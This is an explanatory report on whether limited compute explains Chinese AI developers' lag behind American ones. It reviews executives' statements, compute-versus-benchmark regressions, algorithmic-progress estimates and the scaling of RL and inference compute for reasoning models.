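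ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* highlights another of Liang's remarks, about Huawei's chip allocations. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate here, the remark supports the evidence from V4's weights that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. It also means that DeepSeek was short of chips overall but could still get some of the best ones.

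Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that Liang put the lag at six to 18 months and blamed computing power rather than talent. He argued that differences in talent themselves come from compute, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Liang had reasons to emphasise compute, since he was asking investors for money that would help pay for it, and a shortage of chips is a more flattering explanation for being behind than a shortage of talent. But he was speaking privately and put up 40% of the new money himself, so he had less reason to tailor his remarks to Washington or Beijing than he would have had in public.

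Liang also describes limits other than chips. In the translation by The Low Down (2026), he says that exploratory research needs very few chips and mostly requires ideas. He traces DeepSeek's disadvantage in the later stages of training mainly to high-quality data labelled by people, and says that half of the company's core researchers were working on it. He adds that China started later and that the speed at which it can catch up "isn't set by money or cards". He isn't entirely consistent about money, since he says in another answer that DeepSeek can't afford as much labelling as American companies. Still, his willingness to bring up these other limits suggests that he wasn't trying to blame everything on chips.

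### Other Chinese laboratories

Several of Liang's competitors had described the shortage in public at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). His range is higher than Pilz and Khan's figures for ByteDance but includes their average and their figure for DeepSeek.

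Lin also said that OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while Chinese companies were "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which took most of their compute. A developer in this position is at a larger disadvantage in research than in total chips. DeepSeek has coped by neglecting its consumer products, and at one point it considered closing them. Alibaba can't easily do the same because it has a large cloud business.

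Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief AI scientist, warned that the gap with the US "may in fact be widening". He argued that American companies have many unreleased models, so public benchmarks understate their lead. This is plausible, since final training runs for released models use so little of the American companies' R&D compute, but Tang had no more access to the unreleased models than any other outsider. Zhipu had just listed its shares, which gave him a reason to sound optimistic, so his warning is somewhat more credible. It could also have been an appeal for more government support.

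Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, dissented most clearly. He thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years, and pointed to electric cars as an industry where China had caught up quickly. Other speakers put the chance below 20%. Yao agreed that China needed better chipmaking, but he also saw too little willingness to take risks on new research directions. More chips wouldn't necessarily fix that, although companies with few spare chips have good reason to avoid risky experiments.

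When Chinese executives say publicly that export controls hurt them, they give American officials a reason to keep the controls, as IFP's use of Liang's remark shows. If they claimed the controls didn't matter, they would please a domestic audience but find it harder to ask for more chips. These conflicting incentives make it difficult to tell whether their public statements exaggerate the shortage or play it down.

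DeepSeek made a narrower admission in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2. It wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less training compute, and it promised more pretraining. V4-Pro followed four months later with about three times V3's pretraining compute. DeepSeek did not attribute weaknesses in reasoning to a lack of training compute. It also did not test its explanation for the knowledge gap by changing the amount of compute while keeping everything else the same.

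## Statistical studies of training compute and benchmark scores

DeepSeek had good reason to expect more pretraining to help, even without a controlled test. Since 2020, researchers have found that language models improve predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by what they call scaling laws.

The laws concern a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: find the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. At 25%, the loss would be 1.39. A common form of the law is:

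**loss = irreducible loss + a × (training compute)^−b**

The irreducible loss remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent b determines how quickly the rest, the reducible loss, shrinks as compute increases. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in experiments with small models. At that rate, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 19% of what is left. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. A 2022 study found an exponent of 0.154 with different data, at which halving would take about 90 times as much.

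Loss is only a partial guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on RL. Researchers use benchmark scores to relate compute to capability more directly.

### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. They calculated training compute with the formula based on parameters and tokens. Most of the data came from a leaderboard on which 770 models were versions of only 211 base models, so the sample contains far fewer independent training runs than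 models.

Their regression is:

**log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + release period + developer + remainder**

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. Test scores can't rise above 100%, so a straight line fits the log-odds better than the scores.

The coefficient means that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. This raises a score of 50% to about 69% and a score of 80% to about 90%, so the same increase in compute adds fewer points near the top of the scale.

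Dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. After adjusting for compute and developer, models from the last of the three release periods scored 0.69 higher than models from the first. Progress shared by the whole field therefore raised scores about as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have (0.69 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.88, and 10^0.88 ≈ 7.5).

| Term | What it captures | Estimated size |
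|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of the training run | Tenfold compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds |
| Release period | Progress shared by all developers | 7.5× from the first period to the last |
| Developer | Lasting differences between companies | Up to 61× compared with small developers |
| Remainder | Everything else about a particular model | 41× between the 90th and 10th percentiles within major developers |

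The remainder is large. Even models from the same company can differ 41-fold in efficiency, which is enough to raise a score from 50% to 78%. Some of the remainder reflects real differences in data and fine-tuning, but it also includes any errors in the compute figures.

The developer effects partly reflect compute that the formula leaves out. Microsoft and Nvidia lead the ranking, at about 61×, and both are known for small models trained with the help of larger ones. The study puts Nvidia's Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia could use so few tokens because it made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training it on that model's outputs, but the figure doesn't include the larger model's training compute.

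### What the 32% and the 80–90% measure

Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among the major developers' models. Mertens and colleagues calculated these shares by adding compute, release period and developer to the regression in every possible order, recording how much each improved the fit, and averaging the results. The order matters because the factors are correlated. For example, OpenAI's models use a lot of compute, so whichever of "OpenAI" and "high compute" is added first is credited with most of the improvement in fit.

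The better-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This figure comes from breaking down the scores of two individual models. Compute accounts for 77% of the score of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the score of the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The figure is not a share of the variation across models. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, all three factors together explain only 61% of the variation, so compute alone can't explain 80% of it.

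Such a breakdown needs a baseline, since every model uses some compute. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the baseline is about 10^18 FLOP, the scale of a toy model. The 88% is then compute's share of the total difference between GPT-4.5 and a toy model. It is of little use for explaining why one frontier model outperforms another, and if two models were trained with equal compute, compute would explain none of the difference between them.

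The frontier result also depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. The study puts it at 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10^27) FLOP. Epoch AI's ranges for the number of chips and days of training imply 1.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 7 to 32 times less, assuming 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The study attributes an increase of 2.9 to compute, partly offset by GPT-4.5's poor efficiency. Using a compute estimate from the middle of the range implied by Epoch AI's figures would reduce compute's contribution to about 2.0.

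The slope is also uncertain. For the larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 61%. With this slope and the lower compute estimate, compute would contribute about 1.2 of the 2.5. Making both changes probably corrects too much, because overstating the compute of the largest models would make the slope look flatter. Compute is still the largest factor in each of these calculations, but its share at the frontier could be closer to half than to 90%.

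### Why a share of variation is not a causal effect

The share of variation in benchmark scores that compute explains depends on how much compute varies in the sample. If developers had trained every model with exactly 10^25 FLOP, compute would explain none of the variation, even though more compute would still improve every model. In this sample, models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Across a range that wide, compute almost automatically explains a large share of the variation, but competing developers at the frontier usually differ much less in compute.

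The slope is closer to a causal effect only if nothing else changes along with compute. Better-funded developers may also have better staff and data, and any developer is likely to save its best data and engineers for its largest training runs. The developer term adjusts for a company's lasting advantages, but not for advantages that grow over time or that only its flagship model gets. Those advantages would make the estimated effect of compute too large.

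Another bias runs in the opposite direction, because the formula leaves out the compute used for experiments and synthetic data. If those experiments lead to a better training method, the resulting gain appears in the regression as the developer's efficiency rather than as an effect of its chips. Part of what Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce" may therefore come from compute used at an earlier stage.

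### Chinese developers in the regression

DeepSeek gets an estimated 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, a modest advantage with a margin of error from roughly 0.6 to 8 times. The coefficients imply about 7× for Alibaba's Qwen and 23× for 01.AI, another Chinese developer, compared with 5× for Meta, 6× for Google and 10× for OpenAI. The estimates show no clear pattern by country, and some are very imprecise.

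The DeepSeek figure is probably too low because of a data error. The study lists DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation from its total parameters rather than its active ones. This overstates V3's compute about 18-fold, equivalent to about 1.0 in log-odds, and so understates its efficiency by the same factor of 18. The effect of a correction on DeepSeek's average would depend on how many other models the study counts as DeepSeek's and whether their compute is also overstated.

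The mistake matters most in a robustness check, where Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the proprietary models whose compute came from a website's rough estimates. That left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model in the last period. They attribute 1.5 of V3's log-odds gain over Llama 2 70B to compute. Llama 2 scored 30.2% and V3 scored 73.2%, which implies a total gain of about 1.8 (the paper prints 2.5, which doesn't match the scores). When compute is calculated from V3's active parameters, it accounts for only about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the gain. Most of the leading Chinese model's improvement over Llama 2 in this data therefore came from something other than the size of its training run.

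Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead at the frontier without better access to compute. This is plausible, but their regression doesn't test it, because it has no variable for country or for compute access. Compute access is also a poor guide to the size of a single training run.

### Reasoning models and the end of the data

The data stop in March 2025, just as reasoning models were becoming important. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they couldn't measure the compute such models use while answering. When these models were included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the estimated shared progress was 11× instead of 7.5×, and the spread within developers was 186× instead of 41×.

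GPT-5 went against the pattern by using less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training, the stage that includes RL, on a smaller model. A formula that counts only parameters and pretraining tokens would therefore rate GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. Across models more broadly, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

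*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning rather than pretraining, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

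Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. It isn't clear how much of the acceleration came from compute. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, and Raschka wanted to see it plotted against training compute instead. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied more compute and two years of accumulated research at once. If so, even OpenAI's complete loss record wouldn't show how much each contributed.

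### Other attempts to separate compute from algorithms

An older study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), used more than 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard texts. It also attributed most of the improvement to compute (60–95%) and the rest to algorithms (5–40%). It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months, or fell by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 a year. The 7.5× in the newer study is equivalent to about 3.5× a year.

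These rates rest on weak assumptions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates from 1.1× to 300× a year. Some of these estimates, including one by the survey's author, assume that all developers are equally efficient at a given time. If leading developers have both more compute and better methods, a statistical model can fail to separate their effects. A critic calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower as a result. The survey's best guess is 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

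Experiments avoid some of these problems by training models with old and new methods under the same conditions. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Most of this gain is available to Chinese developers, because anyone can download public datasets. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text.

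Individual developers can still differ widely in efficiency. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the startup matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Based on DeepSeek's disclosed figures, Magic would have used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This difference is larger than the average gap in compute access between the leading American and Chinese developers.

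### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Improvements to the transformer since 2017 gave about the same gain at every scale the researchers tested.

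Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360× since 2012:

- switching from LSTMs to transformers: 352×
- dividing compute better between model size and data: 3.7×
- everything else: about 2.6×

The first two grow with scale and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20×. On this view, developers with large budgets gained far more from the same published ideas than developers with small ones.

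Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* by testing individual techniques on a small model. The techniques they had classed as compute-dependent either had no benefit or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every size.

Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the Gundlach study, objected that it extrapolated from LSTMs trained with less than 10^17 FLOP to runs of 10^23 FLOP. The exponents could change over that range, and small errors in them would greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

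Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that American developers are more efficient than Chinese ones today. Both use transformers, so the huge gain over LSTMs cancels out when they are compared. Gundlach and colleagues similarly point out that measured progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers, over which its advantage stays at about 2×.

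Scale could still matter for methods that nobody has published. If a technique does nothing in small experiments, a developer that can't run large ones may reject it or never find it, though it could copy the technique once someone else published it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that multiplies efficiency by only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by 4 at 10^25 FLOP. Davidson expects the effect to be small when compute grows only about threefold between measurements, which suggests that it would also be modest between developers whose training runs differ by that much.

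### From a compute gap to a time lag

Estimates of efficiency gains can be used to predict roughly how far a developer with less compute should trail. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, with gains of about 1.6× a year when data and model size are held fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the high end, with gains of 16× to 60× a year.

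Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they measure. MIRI follows the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, while Mertens and colleagues estimate the average efficiency of all models. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, average efficiency rose 7.5-fold, but the least compute that any major developer needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The models that need the least compute often learn from stronger ones, so MIRI's measure is less suitable for tracking progress at the frontier but more relevant to a developer following behind it.

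Suppose a Chinese developer always trains with a tenth of its American rival's compute and benefits equally from better methods. The table shows how long it would take to match a given American model, first if its compute stays constant and then if its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Lag with constant compute | Lag with growing compute |
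|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 4.9 years | 15 months |
| Patel and Han | 1.9× | 3.6 years | 14 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 3.1 years | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.5–2.8× | 2.2–2.5 years | 11–12 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.8 years | 10 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1 year | 7 months |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 7–10 months | 5–7 months |

If compute keeps growing, every estimate gives a lag of 5 to 15 months. A developer with a tenth of the training compute can therefore trail by months, even if compute is the main cause of progress. It keeps catching up with older American models but remains behind the newest ones.

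The calculation assumes that the follower's training runs keep growing. DeepSeek's pretraining compute rose only about threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, or 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the middle estimate of 3.5× would give a lag of about 13 months instead of 10, and the lag would lengthen if American runs kept growing faster.

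## Experiments on compute and reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main regression, but experiments can cover them. Researchers can change only one model's RL or inference compute and measure how its scores change. The published experiments are far smaller than leading developers' training runs, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to those runs.

### How RL produces a reasoning model

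RL repeats a short cycle thousands of times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical version:

1. The software picks 48 mathematics problems, and the model writes 16 separate attempts at each, or 768 in total. Each attempt can be about 14,000 tokens long.
2. A program checks the final answers and scores each attempt as right or wrong.
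3. The software compares each score with the average for the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely.
5. The updated model starts on the next batch of problems.

Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Habits such as checking a result or switching to another method spread when the attempts that contain them succeed more often. In the best-known version of the comparison step, which DeepSeek used for R1, the size of the adjustment depends on:

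**advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores**

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, although the attempts used just as much compute.

This means hard problems take a lot of compute. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of including a success. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 230 attempts.

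### Why generating attempts takes so much compute

In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process many tokens at once. In RL, the model first has to write its own training text one token at a time, which is slowed by the same memory limits as all inference. The developer also can't keep reusing old attempts, because every update changes the model.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier measurements in which generating attempts took from roughly 70% to over 90% of the time for each training step. In the paper's own tests, generation took 49% of the time with ordinary answers and 58% with longer reasoning. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, 64 of the 80 chips only generated attempts.

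Many of those chips are idle or nearly idle part of the time, because attempts vary greatly in length and, in the simplest arrangement, the update can't begin until the longest one ends. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that the average speed per chip fell from 13.71 trillion FLOP/s to 0.11 trillion as the last long attempts finished. Even the higher speed is less than 5% of an A100's peak. *TIDE* (2026) reports that, in tests on mathematics and database problems, idle and inefficient chip time made up 17–40% of the chip-hours in each step.

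The problem is worse when the model works as an agent, using software tools over many turns, because it also has to wait for the tools. In *ROSE* (2026), three-quarters of the agent attempts finished within the first 30% of the generation time, and the chips spent the remaining 70% on the slowest quarter.

Developers reduce the waiting by overlapping generation and training. For its V4.1-Flash model, DeepSeek (2026) pauses unfinished attempts once enough others have finished, updates the model, and lets the new version continue the paused ones. Part of each resumed attempt therefore comes from an older version of the model, which can make training less stable.

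Because chip utilization is so low during RL, a chip-hour of RL usually involves far fewer operations than a chip-hour of pretraining. RL therefore looks smaller relative to pretraining when compute is measured in FLOP rather than chip-hours.

### Three kinds of compute to scale

A developer that wants a better reasoning model can spend more compute in three places:

| Kind of compute | What more of it provides | When the developer pays |
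|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | More knowledge and a better starting point for RL | Once per model |
| RL | Better reasoning methods, used more reliably | Once per model |
| Inference | Longer reasoning about a particular question | For every answer |

RL and inference compute are hard to separate in practice, because RL teaches a model to make good use of a long answer. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) compared Anthropic's first reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably based on. With answers of equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from answers about 30 times as long, which the ordinary model couldn't use productively.

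### The RL scaling curve

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a long RL run from its early stages. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They first tested individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. To check the combination, they removed one choice at a time and trained again for 16,000 chip-hours. Their largest run took 100,000 chip-hours.

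They measured progress on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted this curve:

**pass rate = starting rate + (ceiling − starting rate) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)**

The pass rate, which is the share of attempts that are correct, follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of RL compute. The ceiling is the rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute, and the midpoint is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain. The steepness determines how quickly the pass rate rises around the midpoint.

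Suppose a model starts at 0%, with a ceiling of 60%, a steepness of 1 and a midpoint of 10,000 chip-hours:

| RL compute (chip-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5% | |
| 10,000 | 30.0% | 24.5 points |
| 100,000 | 54.5% | 24.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.4% | 4.9 points |

A tenfold gap in RL compute therefore produces a gap of about 25 points between developers with 10,000 and 100,000 chip-hours, but only about 5 points between developers with 100,000 and 1,000,000. In the second case, a better training recipe can matter more than chips. If the developer with 100,000 chip-hours found a way to raise its ceiling to 70%, it would score 63.6% and overtake the developer with 1,000,000.

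A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the largest run closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 chip-hours and gave a ceiling of 64.5%. Three repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 2 points on any fitted ceiling. But each curve applies to only one model and one set of problems. A developer whose scores level off can start again with a larger model or harder problems, and one with more chips can do this sooner.

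### What raises the ceiling

| Design choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Newer formulas for turning scores into updates | Much higher ceiling |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| No longer training on problems the model nearly always solves | Higher ceiling |
| Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens | Higher ceiling but slower early progress |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher ceiling but slower early progress |
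| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Overlapping generation and training more closely | Faster approach to a similar ceiling |
| How the software averages and normalizes scores | Mostly the speed of approach |

The 32-bit arithmetic helps because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to these mismatches, and higher precision reduces them.

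The division between ceiling and speed is less clear than the table suggests. When Khatri and colleagues removed choices one at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. The 32-bit arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in that test, although it helped a larger one. This may explain why *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision among the choices that mainly affect speed. A change that fixes a weakness in one recipe may do little in another where that weakness has already been fixed.

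Some of these improvements are very easy to copy. Khatri and colleagues took both the 32-bit fix and their preferred update formula from work by MiniMax, whose R&D compute budget was a small fraction of OpenAI's. A developer with relatively few chips can evidently discover methods that matter at larger scales. American companies publish less about their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they already had the same ones.

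Other improvements need more chips. Larger batches and longer attempts performed worse at first and overtook the alternatives only later, so short tests could miss their benefits. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by stopping a run halfway and using the curve to estimate the final result. The larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute, but it had needed more pretraining.

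### How far the curve can be trusted

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same curve in October 2026 on a wider range of tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on mathematics alone and on mathematics mixed with code. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

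Predictions were accurate for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. A simpler formula, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, fitted the first 200 steps about as well as the S-curve. The two differ only later, when the S-curve flattens. After step 200, scores for the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler formula, while scores for the model trained on the mixture flattened.

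Fitted ceilings are therefore doubtful when a run stops before its curve has flattened. For the mathematics-trained model on one coding benchmark, the best fit put the ceiling at 100% and the midpoint above a million chip-hours, hundreds of times the largest amount in the data. Most of the study's other midpoints were between about 600 and 1,600 chip-hours.

Training in one field also had mixed effects on others. Mathematics training raised the Qwen model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 14.3% to 33.1%, and on a coding test from 29.4% to 35.3%, but its score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. A Google model trained on the same mathematics problems improved at using tools and got worse on one of the coding tests. Spending more compute on one kind of problem therefore doesn't reliably make a model better overall, and a developer needs suitable problems and graders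 in many fields.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the models many attempts at each problem. On the 2024 competition, mathematics training more than doubled the Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt, but with 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. Much of the gain came from more consistent use of methods the original model already had. On a planning task that the original model almost always failed, RL increased the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so RL can also make very rare successes common enough to be useful.

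### RL still depends on pretraining

If RL builds mainly on what a model can already do, better pretraining should make RL more effective. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Chess experiments are affordable, and a program can check every move.

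Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more data improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained largely on mathematical text. A developer with less pretraining compute would therefore also gain less from each chip-hour of RL, unless better data or methods made up the difference.

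The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also changed as budgets grew. With a small budget, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. If this pattern continues at much larger scales, developers with the most compute have the most reason to devote a large share of it to RL. The largest pretraining budget in the main chess experiments was 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, about 150,000 times less than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, so the exact shares are no guide for frontier developers.

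Most academic RL runs are just as far from the frontier. *RollVerify* (2026) cuts an RL run on an 8-billion-parameter model from 98.1 chip-days, or about 2,400 chip-hours, to 57.5 chip-days. Khatri and colleagues' largest run used about 100,000 chip-hours, 42 times as many as the *RollVerify* run before the improvements. According to Ord, xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and a cluster of that size uses 100,000 chip-hours in half an hour.

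### How scores rise with inference compute

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, lets users set reasoning effort on a scale from 1 to 100. During RL, DeepSeek told the model the requested effort and subtracted points for long reasoning. The penalty per token was smaller at higher effort, so the model learned to reason at greater length when users requested higher effort.

| Benchmark | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
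|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning-intensive benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The higher setting used about 2.5 times as many tokens with the same model parameters, so extra inference compute alone added 8 or 9 points. Most of the gain came from the first increases in the setting. On agent tasks, the last increase, to 100, made attempts 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improved results only marginally.

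These results are close to an older rule of thumb. Ord estimated from several OpenAI and Anthropic models that 100 times as much inference compute typically raises a score from 20% to 80%, which is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds for each tenfold increase. The gains in the table are 1.0 to 1.8 per tenfold increase.

A developer with few chips can run a few thousand benchmark questions at maximum effort, but offering that effort to millions of users is much harder. The same chips can produce only about 40% as many answers at effort 100 as at effort 25. A shortage of inference compute can therefore limit what customers receive without lowering a model's best published scores.

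Ord also estimated that RL compute is much less productive than inference compute. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much RL compute raised a mathematics score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, RL compute would need to increase 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, called the data on RL thin and argued that RL had probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. It also pointed out that RL can teach a model to do tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute.

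### How much RL compute developers have used

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, with about 100,000 H800-hours of RL. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the pretraining compute, measured in chip-hours. The run would take about two days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used for V3 and cost about $200,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for R1 itself, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP of RL, or 20% of V3's pretraining compute, at a cost of about $1 million. That is more than the R1-Zero run could have used, since its 100,000 H800-hours would provide only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP even at full 16-bit speed. At a more realistic 10% utilization, R1-Zero's RL took about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or around 1% of V3's pretraining compute. R1 may have needed more RL than R1-Zero, but the 20% estimate looks high.

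American developers have mostly disclosed ratios:

- **o1 to o3:** OpenAI showed a tenfold increase in training compute between two models released four months apart. Epoch AI concludes that the chart almost certainly refers to RL compute.
- **Grok 3 to Grok 4:** Khatri and colleagues describe a similar jump. A chart from xAI's launch in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4's RL used about as much compute as its pretraining.
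- **Llama-Nemotron Ultra:** Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours of RL on a model derived from Llama 3.1 405B, or less than 1% of the original model's pretraining compute.

These figures date from 2024 and 2025. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions or billions. Later that year, Epoch AI predicted that RL compute would soon catch up with the largest total training budgets, and that its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, the same rate as training compute as a whole.

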